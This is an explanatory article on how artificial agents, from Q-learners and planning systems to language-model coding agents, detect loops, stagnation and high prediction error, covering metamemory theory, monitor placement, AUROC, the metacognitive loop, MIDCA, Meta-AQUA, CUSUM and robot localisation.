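# How artificial agents monitor and correct themselves: detecting loops, stagnation and high prediction error

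## Monitoring and control: the basic ideas

An artificial agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out and reading the results. Self-monitoring means that the agent, or a component attached to it, watches this work, detects signs of trouble and changes what happens next. Psychologists developed the basic vocabulary while studying how people judge their own memory and reasoning. Computer scientists borrowed it for planning programs and robots, and more recently for agents built on large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Trouble can be hard to notice because an agent that has stopped making progress often keeps issuing commands and producing text, with no error message to alert the user.

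### A failing test, run again

Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code describes a short, successful run in which the agent has to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass. If the edit had missed the fault, the tests would have failed as before, and the agent could have kept rerunning them without changing anything.

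This agent is in a loop because it repeats an action and gets nothing new from it. It is also stagnating, because the number of failing tests, the obvious measure of progress here, stays at three. The first rerun also produced a high prediction error, meaning a large difference between what the agent predicted (the tests will pass) and what it observed. By the fourth rerun, any sensible forecast based on the earlier results is that the tests will fail, so the prediction error has dropped to almost zero while the loop and the stagnation continue.

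Loops, stagnation and high prediction error can also occur alone. An agent waiting for a long compilation may send the same status query ten times and get "still running" each time. The agent is looping, but the compilation is advancing and the agent expected every answer. An agent looking for a bug may open a new file at every step, find roughly what the file's name suggests, and get no closer to the bug. It is stagnating without repeating itself or being surprised. An agent that expects its edit to fix one of three failing tests, then sees all three pass, has made a large prediction error while the run is going well.

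A detector has to be designed for the anomaly it is meant to catch (an anomaly being any departure from expectation large enough to flag). It can find repetition in a list of past actions, but it needs a measure of progress to detect stagnation and a prediction to detect prediction error. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a small feasibility study of monitors for language-model agents, sorts an agent's condition into on track, looping, drifting away from the task, and stuck. For one monitor, Khan and Khan had only 35 labelled examples, so they merged the three bad conditions into a single label, "degraded". This made the classifier easier to train, but the merged label doesn't show what kind of help the agent needs.

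### Two levels

The standard model of self-monitoring comes from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides mental processes into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a running model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the reverse flow, which changes what the object level does by starting, continuing or ending an action.

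They also sketch arrangements in which a part is missing, and these have counterparts in software. A hard limit that stops every agent after fifty steps is close to control without monitoring, because it reads only the step count. They call monitoring without control a "spylike" mechanism, like a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. A log file that nobody opens until the run is over works this way. In another of their examples, two department chairmen discussing their departments inform each other as equals, so neither is the other's meta level. The same would be true of two software agents that only swap notes.

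A person who cannot think of a name first has a quick feeling of knowing, a sense of whether the name is in memory. This feeling comes before any real search and determines whether one starts. People can form this judgement faster than they can retrieve the answer. If they search, they try a cue, perhaps the last occasion on which the name came up, or the letters of the alphabet in turn. If no candidate comes to mind, they continue only while they are still willing to spend the time and the feeling of knowing stays above some threshold. The search belongs to the object level, the feeling of knowing is monitoring, and the decision to go on or stop is control. Nelson and Narens report that people with a stronger feeling of knowing search longer before giving up.

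Monitoring can guide control even when it is inaccurate. A person asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney and feel sure they know the answer. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens cite, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, then recalled 49% of the items. Their monitoring was very inaccurate, but it still determined when they stopped studying.

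The model had a forerunner in the test-operate-test-exit unit, which George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram set out in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, such a unit compares the present state with the desired one, acts to reduce the difference, compares again, and exits when no difference remains. The usual example, which the teaching summary *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* repeats, is a person hammering a nail, who tests whether it is flush with the surface, strikes it if it is not, and tests again. A coding agent that alternates edits and tests works in much the same way. But the unit exits only when it succeeds, so if the nail has hit steel, the hammering never ends. A further process, at a meta level, has to compare each test result with the previous one and detect that the blows no longer move the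 nail. Symbolic agents later ran the two levels as a cycle of noting an anomaly, assessing it and guiding a response.

Metamemory, a term the psychologist John Flavell coined in the 1970s, is the judging of one's own memory. Examples include the feeling of knowing and a student's estimate of how much of a chapter they will remember on exam day.

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do, as when a chess program decides whether to keep examining a position or move. *Metareasoning*, a manifesto by the computer scientists Michael Cox and Anita Raja, uses the term for both the control of computation and the monitoring of reasoning. In the mathematical version of metareasoning, a program selects the computations that maximise the value of its decisions minus a penalty for the computation used to reach them.

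### How a language-model agent works

A language model by itself turns one text into another. A program makes it an agent by calling it repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

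One round of choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result is a step. A run is one attempt at a task from first step to last, and its record is the trajectory. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write the trajectory as

τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

where each a is an action, such as a model call or a tool call, and each o is what the agent observes afterwards. In this notation a loop is a stretch in which the same or equivalent pairs of a and o recur. Stagnation is a stretch in which no o is nearer the goal than those before it. The prediction error at step i is the distance between oᵢ and the observation that the agent or its monitor predicted.

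The prompt grows at every step because each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. Codex keeps no stored conversation on the server, so the model's only record of the run is what the program sends with each request. A failed attempt stays in that record and influences the next choice. The record's length is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one call can take in and produce. As a conversation approaches that limit, the program replaces older history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive this. Presumably the details of what the agent has already tried can also be lost, and the model would need them to recognise that it is in a loop.

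Nothing in the cycle guarantees that it will end, so developers set a step limit. Anthropic's toolkit lets them cap the number of steps or the money spent, and without a cap the run continues until the model finishes on its own. Caps are crude because a low one can stop a useful run, while a high one lets a looping agent continue until it reaches the cap. A limit of two steps, for example, would have stopped the successful run described earlier before the agent made its edit.

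### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can sit in the same model that does the task, in a second model, or in ordinary code around the agent. The simplest way to use the same model is to prompt it to review its recent steps before choosing the next. Khan and Khan's prompted monitor also uses the agent's own model, but in a separate call. Every second step, the model receives the three most recent steps and returns one of the four conditions, a one-sentence reason and, if needed, guidance for the agent. This increases computation by 10 to 12%.

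The monitor can be a second model. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku system in which one neural network fills in the grid, another picks out the entries that are probably wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them. The monitor can also be ordinary code, which takes even less compute. Anthropic's toolkit offers "hooks", pieces of a developer's own code that run at fixed points, such as just before or after a tool call. Hooks add nothing to the prompt, and they can block a call, so that the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. A hook can detect loops by counting identical calls.

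Khan and Khan's other monitor, a probe, does not fit neatly into any of these places. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the network at a given layer while it processes text. This one added no measurable computing time. It uses information that a reader of the transcript lacks, but it is separate from the model, which benefits from it only once the program puts a message into the prompt.

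Researchers disagree about which of these arrangements count as metacognition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two strict conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that a model's report about itself must depend on its internal states and not on cues that anyone could find in the input. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. The second is that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's task-related representations. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the magnitude of a hidden state passes a threshold. Its output could be reliably right but would not count as introspection. By these standards, neither a call counter nor a second model that reads the transcript is metacognition.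 A monitor inside the same model might qualify, though Singh and colleagues find the present evidence insufficient.

Other authors define metacognition by its function. Shakarian counts separately trained error detectors as metacognitive because they trigger a reconsideration of the output. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) applies the term to a second agent that hands the task to a human when the first agent has made the same call with the same parameters, say, three times. Upreti and colleagues score metacognitive monitoring from observable behaviour, regardless of the system's internal design. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, also use the term broadly, but distinguish two kinds by who controls the agent's learning. Metacognition is intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning, and extrinsic if a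 fixed, human-designed procedure makes them.

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the field, found no consensus on how to define metacognition, and adopted a broad definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise observes that researchers apply the term to anything from confidence scores to a model's written reflections on its output. Psychologists also disagree. Some hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only when a creature explicitly judges itself to be uncertain, while others accept feelings of uncertainty, and so credit monkeys and infants with metacognition. The strict sense matters for claims about what a model knows of itself, but much less to an engineer with a looping agent, since a counter can catch the repeated test run whether or not it is called metacognitive.

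### Detection rate, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor, wherever it sits, can miss a failing run or raise a false alarm about one that was going well. How often it makes each error depends partly on how well it can tell failing runs from good ones and partly on how readily it raises a flag. Nelson and Narens insist on separating these two factors. They cite studies in which marijuana lowered people's threshold for answering but didn't affect their memory, so they were more likely to offer wrong answers but recalled the right one just as often.

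Suppose a monitor gives each of nine runs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for runs it rates more likely to fail. The four runs that later fail score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five that succeed score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The monitor flags runs that score above a threshold, which someone must choose. The detection rate is the share of failing runs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of succeeding runs that it flags.

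| Threshold | Failing runs flagged | Detection rate | Succeeding runs flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Researchers can describe it without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The four failures and five successes here form 20 pairs. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all five successes, those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The failure therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an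 AUROC of 0.75. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though the scores would mean something different as probabilities. It is also less reliable when estimated from a small sample. Khan and Khan report an AUROC of 0.840 for their probe, but this comes from the 35 labelled examples, and they chose the best of four layers by the same measure, which tends to inflate the result.

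Choosing the threshold means deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. Khan and Khan express this as a weighted sum, with weight α on missed trouble, β on unnecessary interruptions and γ on the computation used, and they assume α > β > γ. The resulting number of interruptions depends heavily on how often runs fail. At the middle threshold in the table, a monitor watching 1,000 runs of which 40 fail would catch 30 of the failures and raise 192 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would point to a failing run.

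## How an agent notices that an expectation has failed

Many monitors compare what happens with an expectation, which is what the agent or its monitor predicts will happen if all goes well. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes two machines that lacked the right expectations. A robot vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, ran into a fence it could not see and kept trying to drive forward until people had to shut it down to save its motors. Mission control ordered a satellite to turn towards a distant star but left out the command to turn back, so its dish pointed away from Earth and no further orders could reach it. The vehicle could have detected a problem if it had expected to move when it drove forward, and the satellite could have done so if it had expected regular contact with Earth. Neither would have needed to know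 anything about fences or missing commands.

### The metacognitive loop

Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and their colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a general procedure for such cases, the metacognitive loop. The agent notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response to it. An earlier essay, *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005), presents the loop as a remedy for brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to break down in circumstances their designers did not plan for.

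To note an anomaly, the agent needs expectations about the result of each action and about its overall performance. To assess the anomaly, it works out the kind of problem, how serious it is and which responses are available. It then carries out one response and checks whether it works.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a program that moves trains in response to spoken or typed requests. A user says "Send the Boston train to New York", and the program picks the wrong one of several trains at Boston. The user replies, "No, send the Boston train to New York." The original program, TRAINS-96, sent the same train again. The version with a metacognitive loop detects that the user has rejected an action and then apparently asked for it again. It infers that it may have misunderstood which train "the Boston train" means, so it sends a different train, or asks for the train's name if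 there is no other at Boston.

The program reasons in active logic, a formal system designed to tolerate contradictions. In ordinary logic, a contradiction makes reasoning useless because every statement follows from it. Active logic makes each inference take one time step, so at any moment the program has drawn only some of the conclusions it could draw. If a statement P and its negation are both present at step *i*, a rule adds a statement at step *i* + 1 recording that they conflict. The program can then stop using both until it has decided between them. This rule detects only direct contradictions. Beliefs can also be inconsistent in ways that emerge only after many inferences, and for sufficiently expressive languages no general method can find all of these inconsistencies.

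Anderson and colleagues argue that it takes less effort for an agent to monitor its own performance than to monitor the world. The world is vast and always changing, and a designer can't know in advance which parts of it will matter. The agent is comparatively small, and its designer knows which measures of performance to track. A change in the world that harms performance will show up in those measures, and the agent can ignore other changes. The agent may still have to examine the world to find out what went wrong, but by then it is looking for something specific. If it never finds the cause, it can still ask for help, try something at random or move on to other work.

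The argument is persuasive for mistakes an agent can recover from, but weaker when the first mistake does serious harm, because performance falls only after the harm has begun.

### Three unexpected rewards

The group tested the loop on Q-learning, a method by which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state. The agent keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for every combination of state and action. This number estimates how much reward will follow from that action if the agent acts as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After every action the agent corrects the relevant entry:

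Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest Q-value among the actions b available there. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The expression in square brackets is a prediction error, the gap between the old estimate and what the agent's latest experience implies. The table gives the agent its policy, which is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. With a small probability ε, the agent takes a random action instead, to keep exploring.

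A standard Q-learner already adapts to change, since its table will eventually reflect new rewards. The experiment measured how much a monitor could speed this up. The agent moved around an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners, for example 10 and −10, 25 and 5, or 19 and 21. After collecting a reward, it restarted from a random square. After 10,000 actions the experimenters abruptly switched the rewards, and the agent continued for another 10,000. They tested 22 switches and ran each one 20 times, with α at 0.5, γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05. They scored performance as the agent's average reward per turn divided by the average an ideal policy would earn.

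To compare large and small changes, they estimated the size of each one:

degree = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares in which the agent should now head for the other corner, V⁺ is the number of penalties that have become rewards, and V⁻ is the number of rewards that have become penalties. Swapping 19 and 21 scores 0 because the best direction stays the same in every square. Swapping 10 and −10 reverses the best direction in all 64 squares and changes both signs, which gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The standard learner tended to do worse when the change was larger, with a correlation of −0.85.

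Under the simplest monitor, an agent that failed to receive the expected reward three times in a row threw out its policy and started learning from scratch. A more sensitive monitor also raised a warning if a reward took three times as long as expected to arrive, or if the average reward per turn fell to 85% of the expected level. Two further versions kept the policy and responded to warnings by exploring more. The last, which Anderson and colleagues call "sophisticated", graded the seriousness of each warning before choosing a response.

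| Version | Response after three warnings | Average score after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | None | 0.530 |
| Simple monitor | Discard the policy | 0.545 |
| Sensitive monitor | Discard the policy | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Hold ε at 0.8 for 2,000 turns | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | Raise ε to 0.8, then lower it to 0.05 over 2,000 turns | 0.526 |
| Graded monitor | Discard the policy or explore more, depending on seriousness | 0.567 |

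Discarding the policy helped after large changes because the old policy was then worse than none. An agent that has learned to head for one corner keeps heading there after the reward has become a penalty. The change has to spread through the table from square to square, and until it does, the agent keeps visiting squares that no longer lead to a reward. An agent that starts again with an empty table has no old values to unlearn. After the swap of 19 and 21, however, the old policy was still almost ideal, so the agent with the simple monitor discarded it only to relearn much the same policy.

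The sensitive monitor reacted faster to large changes, but it also reacted to minor dips that had nothing to do with the switch. In some runs the agent went through three or four policies. The losses from these false alarms nearly cancelled the gains from reacting faster, so the sensitive monitor's average was almost the same as the simple monitor's.

Extra exploration does poorly in the table because it lowers scores at first and the averages cover only 10,000 turns. Over the last 2,000 turns, the agent with steady exploration scored 0.70, against 0.64 for the sensitive monitor and 0.60 for standard Q-learning. Anderson and colleagues expect that in longer runs its overall average would also have been higher.

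The graded monitor gave each warning between one and four points. A slow reward or a drop in average performance scored two. An unexpected reward scored from one to four, depending on whether its sign had changed, how valuable it had been and how far it had fallen. If three warnings added up to more than seven points, the agent discarded its policy. Otherwise it raised ε by a tenth of the total and let it fall back over 2,000 turns. For example, a fall in reward from 25 to 5 scores three points, so three such falls total nine and make the agent discard its policy. A fall from 21 to 19 scores one point, so three of them raise ε by only 0.3. The monitor also ignored repeated warnings of slow or poor rewards within 50 turns, and after each response it waited 2,000 turns before responding again.

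This version did at least as well as standard Q-learning after changes of every size. It did worse than the sensitive monitor after some of the largest changes, because the agent had seen too little of the new world to recognise how much had changed and so chose the mild response. Overall, it beat standard Q-learning by 0.037, or about 7%.

That is a modest gain in a very simple world. Anderson and colleagues defend using a simple world by arguing that recovery should be harder in complex ones, so a problem that appears even on a small grid is probably common. But the rewards in their grid never varied by chance, which made anomalies unusually easy to note. Where rewards are noisy, a monitor needs statistics to tell a real change from bad luck. The group also tested two other learning algorithms, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, in similar experiments. Changes harmed both in much the same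 way, and the group inferred that the loop would help them equally.

### When noticing pays

Anderson and colleagues express the trade-off behind these results as a condition. Over a given period, let D be the number of true detections and V the average value of responding to one. Let F be the number of false alarms and I the average cost of an unnecessary response. Monitoring improves performance when

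D × V > F × I

They measure V and I by comparing performance over time with and without the response. V is the performance the agent gains by recovering sooner, and I is the performance it loses while recovering from an unnecessary response. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, where a monitor caught 30 failures and raised 192 false alarms, V would have to be more than 6.4 times I for the responses to improve performance overall.

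The condition explains why the sensitive monitor gained so little. That monitor increased D, but it also increased F, and its response was as drastic as before. The graded monitor used the same kinds of warning as the sensitive one, but it reduced F by ignoring repeats and I by reserving its most drastic response for serious cases. Recent work on language-model agents uses a similar condition, based on the share of failing runs that a response rescues and the share of succeeding runs that it ruins.

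The condition does not include the computation that monitoring requires. The Q-learner's monitor needed almost no computation because it only had to keep a few averages, but computation matters more when the monitor is a large program.

The loop also cannot detect a change in a place that the agent has learned to avoid. Suppose one corner of the grid holds 10 and the other −10, and the −10 rises to 35 while the 10 stays the same. The agent keeps collecting the 10 it expects, on time, so its monitor detects no error. It could discover the better reward only by chance. Even on a square next to that corner, with ε at 0.05 and four possible actions, the probability of a random move into the corner is 1.25% per turn, and the agent's policy keeps it away from such squares.

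Anderson and colleagues suggest directed exploration as a remedy, in which the monitor sends the agent to places it has rarely visited. This would help only if something else had already triggered the monitor, or if the agent explored on a schedule. Exploration can also be dangerous outside a simulation, which they say is why NASA discourages random departures from established procedure.

### What a planning agent expects

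The Q-learner's expectations are a few numbers, whereas a symbolic agent represents the world as statements such as "block A is on block B". It plans with models of its actions, which list the conditions required before each action and the effects that should follow. These effects are its expectations, so after stacking A on B, the agent can check whether A is on B.

The agent then has to decide how much to check. *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations* warns that agents whose expectations are too narrow may miss discrepancies that matter. For example, a robot might pick up a parcel, drive to a door and open it. If it checks only the effect of its latest action, it will confirm that the door is open but won't notice if it dropped the parcel on the way. If it compares every fact about the building with its last observation, it will raise an alarm when somebody switches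 on a light. One compromise is to check the accumulated effects of all its actions so far, which are that the robot is at the door, the door is open and the parcel is still in its grip. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) classifies and compares the different forms of expectation.

An agent that detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes can make a new plan for the same goal. In goal-driven autonomy, the agent can also change the goal. It looks for an explanation of the discrepancy and forms a new goal based on that explanation. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced this framework and an agent called ARTUE in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. They tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation and found that each of its components, including the ones for explanation and goal management, contributed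 to its performance.

The explanation matters because an anomaly isn't always a problem. Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014) point out in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* that an agent should look for problems in relation to its current goals, since many unexpected events don't affect them. An explanation can also direct the agent to a cause, and removing the cause may be better than removing its effects.

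### A builder, a fire and an arsonist

Paisner and colleagues show this with MIDCA (the Metacognitive, Integrated, Dual-Cycle Architecture). In its object-level cycle, the agent perceives the world, interprets it, evaluates its goals, chooses a goal, plans and acts. A second cycle, at the meta level, does the same for the agent's own reasoning. The 2014 experiment uses only the object-level cycle.

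MIDCA has two ways of interpreting an observation. The fast one, the data-driven D-track, counts how often each kind of statement appears in the agent's observations and raises an alarm when the distribution of these counts shifts. Its only expectation is that the future will resemble the past. A small neural network then identifies the type and severity of the anomaly, and a classifier trained on labelled examples proposes a goal. The slower K-track uses explicit knowledge. It searches a library of explanation patterns (stored templates of cause and effect) for one that accounts for the event.

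The agent's job is to build towers of blocks, each with a triangular roof. A hidden arsonist in the simulation sets blocks on fire. The agent can see that a block is burning but not how the fire began.

Suppose block A catches fire. Statements that a block is on fire begin to appear on the D-track. The classifier produces the goal that A should not be on fire, and the agent turns this into the task of extinguishing A, then returns to building. Fires take priority over construction, so the agent will interrupt its work in the same way for each new fire.

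The K-track treats the same fire differently. Picking up a triangle is routine and triggers no further analysis, but a burning block counts as a violent event, which makes it worth explaining. The program retrieves a pattern in which an arsonist lights an object, the lighting produces heat, and the heat makes the object burn. It then looks for the earliest cause in this chain that the agent could remove, which is the act of lighting. The agent can prevent this by removing either the arsonist or the means of ignition. The program chooses the arsonist, and the agent adopts the goal of apprehending him.

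Paisner and colleagues compared three agents over 1,000 time steps. At each step the arsonist, while free, had a 40% chance of starting a fire. An agent earned one point for every block that was not burning in a tower when it completed the tower. The agent that ignored fires built the most towers, but most were burning when it finished them, and it scored about 238. The agent with only the D-track put fires out as they appeared. It built fewer towers and scored 367, or 54% more. The agent with both tracks caught the arsonist early, built nearly as many towers as the first agent and scored 584. This is about 2.45 times the first agent's score, an improvement of roughly 145%. (Paisner and colleagues print "245.4% better", which appears to be a slip.)

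The gap between 367 and 584 comes from treating a cause instead of its symptoms, but the designers had already given the K-track knowledge about arsonists, and in this world an arsonist set every fire. If faulty wiring had caused the fires, the same agent would presumably have looked for an arsonist who did not exist. The D-track needs less knowledge, since four examples were enough to train the part of the classifier that responds to fire. However, its designers have to prepare new examples and retrain it whenever the world changes, even slightly.

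### Explaining a failure of one's own reasoning

Besides explaining events in the world, such as the fire, an agent may have to explain why its own reasoning went wrong, and for that it needs a record of the reasoning. Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program (Cox and Ram, 1999), uses explanation patterns as it reads to work out why the characters act as they do. To keep a record of its reasoning, it stores a trace of each mental operation, with labels such as "Infer" and "Pose Question", and links each label to the facts involved.

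When Meta-AQUA fails to understand a story, it applies the same technique to its own trace. A second library holds patterns of failed reasoning, including contradictions, impasses, false expectations and failures of memory. Each pattern indicates where in the trace the fault probably lies and specifies a way of learning that could repair it. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story unlike any the program has processed. The trace matches the pattern for a novel situation, which points to the explanations that proved inadequate. Meta-AQUA then sets a goal of generalising these explanations to cover the new story and chooses a learning algorithm to do so. It would need a different repair if it had stored the right explanation but failed to retrieve it.

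A trace can also reveal repetition. The predecessor of Metacat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters, would try the same wrong answer over and over. Metacat checks its trace for such repeats and suppresses the ideas behind them so that it can try others. If it has to do this too often without making progress, it gives up.

MIDCA's second cycle adopted Meta-AQUA's approach and made it more formal. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) defines an expectation about reasoning as a triple of the mental state before an operation, the operation itself and the mental state after it. For planning, the triple specifies a goal in memory beforehand and a plan afterwards. If the planner finishes without a plan, the expectation has failed, even though nothing unexpected has happened in the world.

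One example is a gardening agent that has to kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones. Its model of spraying omits the fact that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When the agent sprays an invasive plant, the native plant beside it dies. The object level treats this as an ordinary discrepancy and tries to explain it. If the agent had seen another gardener spraying nearby, that would have explained the death, and the agent would have set a goal to stop that gardener. Here it finds no explanation. The meta level expects an explanation to follow every discrepancy, so it flags the missing one. It then retrieves a pattern that fits the circumstances, which is that if the agent sprayed and nobody else was near, its knowledge of spraying is probably incomplete. The agent therefore sets a goal to learn a better model of spraying. A learning algorithm compares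 past examples and finds, for instance, that spraying a square also kills whatever grows directly north of it. The agent adds this effect to its model and uses it in later plans.

Cox and colleagues tested the agent on a 10 by 10 grid with between 1 and 20 goals per problem and 100 random gardens for each number of goals. They ran these 2,000 trials twice, first with three native plants to every invasive one and then with three to every two. The learning agent achieved more of its goals than a standard planning agent in both experiments. Its lead was smaller in the second, where native plants were less often next to invasive ones and the faulty model did less damage.

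These results do not isolate the effect of metacognition. The metacognitive agent could learn and could also reject a harmful goal, while the standard agent could do neither. A learner without a meta level might have corrected the same faulty model. Cox and colleagues consider a comparison with such a learner problematic, because they regard deliberate learning towards a goal as metacognitive. They also concede that under severe time pressure, reasoning about reasoning may waste resources that the task needs.

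### How far these systems have been tested

Even this much testing is unusual. For a systematic review, Nolte and colleagues searched 16 databases for architectures that record their own reasoning and use the record to improve. From 5,689 results they selected 101 reports, published up to 2023, on 35 architectures. Only about 17% of the architectures had been tested quantitatively by having the same agent perform a task with the technique switched on and then off.

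Experimenters had tested six architectures with and without the technique, including Meta-AQUA, MIDCA and CARINA, which monitors its own memory. Five consistently did better with it. The exception was ACT-R, a long-established model of human cognition. Learning from recorded episodes generally made its performance worse, and helped only when the experimenters randomised the problem or made it smaller.

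Tests are scarce partly because some systems cannot work without their meta level. SCADS, a model of how young children discover better ways to add, learns by examining traces of its own calculations. It would not learn at all without these traces, so comparing it with and without them would reveal little about how good its monitoring is.

Nearly all the experiments took place in small artificial settings such as simulated games, letter puzzles and simple arithmetic. Nolte and colleagues found one in the real world, with a robot that played games at about the level of tic-tac-toe. No study compared any two of the architectures, so the reviewers could not determine which approach works best.

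## Prediction error as an alarm signal

The monitors in the grid experiment could use simple rules because the rewards never varied by chance. Most of what an agent observes does vary. For example, tool calls take longer on some days, and sensors are noisy. A monitor for such data has to define how large an error must be, and how long it must last, to count as an anomaly. Statisticians developed a method for this in the 1950s for factory quality control, and monitors for simulated agents and language-model agents now use versions of it.

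### From a prediction to an alarm

Suppose a monitor predicts that an agent's next message will be 200 words long, and the message has 260. The difference of 60 words is the residual. Whether 60 is a lot depends on how accurate such predictions usually are, so the monitor divides the residual by its normal spread, which is the standard deviation of the residuals in runs that went well. The normalised residual is 2 if the spread is 30 words, which is unusual, but 0.5 if the spread is 120 words, which is routine. Dividing by the spread also puts words, seconds and error counts on the same scale.

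The simplest alarm goes off when the size of the normalised residual exceeds a threshold. If residuals follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from zero. With a threshold at that level and independent errors, about one in eight healthy 50-step runs will contain a false alarm. A higher threshold prevents most of these false alarms, but it also makes the monitor more likely to miss a fault that shifts each residual by only one or two standard deviations, even if the fault lasts for many steps.

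A monitor can catch small, lasting shifts by adding up the evidence. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the standard way of doing this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the surprise at step t, the amount by which the size of the prediction error exceeds its usual size, divided by the usual spread. It is negative when a step was more predictable than normal. The monitor subtracts a fixed allowance k at every step to stop ordinary variation from adding up. S starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

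With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 2, six steps might go like this:

| Step | Surprise z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

S reaches 2.3 at the sixth step and triggers the alarm, although no single surprise is larger than 1.3. The "max(0, …)" keeps S from falling below zero when predictions are good, so those steps can't offset later errors. Without it, S would have fallen to −1.2 after two steps and reached only 1.1 by the sixth, too low for an alarm.

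The formula also gives the approximate delay before an alarm. If a fault raises the average surprise to 1.0, S grows by about 0.5 per step and passes the threshold of 2 after about four steps. If the fault raises it only to 0.6, S grows by about 0.1 per step and takes about 20 steps. If the average stays below 0.5, S keeps falling back to zero and passes the threshold only by chance. Page judged such schemes by their average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. The run length should be long when there is no fault, because every alarm is then false, and short after a fault occurs.

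### A robot that has lost its place

A mobile robot needs to know where it is on its map, and it can use its sensor readings to check whether its belief is still plausible. In Monte Carlo localisation, the robot keeps hundreds or thousands of guesses, called particles, each consisting of a position and a heading. When the robot moves, the program moves every guess to match. It then weights each guess by how likely the current sensor readings would be if that guess were correct, and draws a new set of guesses from the old one, favouring those with high weights. After a few rounds, most guesses cluster around the true position.

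This fails if somebody picks up the robot and puts it down elsewhere, a test that roboticists call the kidnapped robot problem. All the guesses are now wrong, and the program can only choose among them. Gamallo, Regueiro and colleagues (2010), in *Omnivision-based KLD-Monte Carlo Localization*, describe a remedy that monitors how well the guesses fit the sensor readings. It keeps two running averages of the weights, and the notes *Monte Carlo Localization* give the rules for updating them:

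w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow (w_avg − w_slow)

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast (w_avg − w_fast)

Here w_avg is the average weight of the current guesses, and α_fast is much larger than α_slow, so w_fast follows recent readings while w_slow reflects a long history. When the program draws a new set of guesses, it replaces each one with a random position with probability

max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

While the readings fit as well as usual, the two averages are about equal and the program adds no random guesses. After a kidnapping, w_fast drops quickly and w_slow hardly moves, so the program scatters random guesses across the map. If one lands near the robot's true position, it gets a high weight and the program copies it many times. The fit then improves, w_fast recovers and the random guesses stop.

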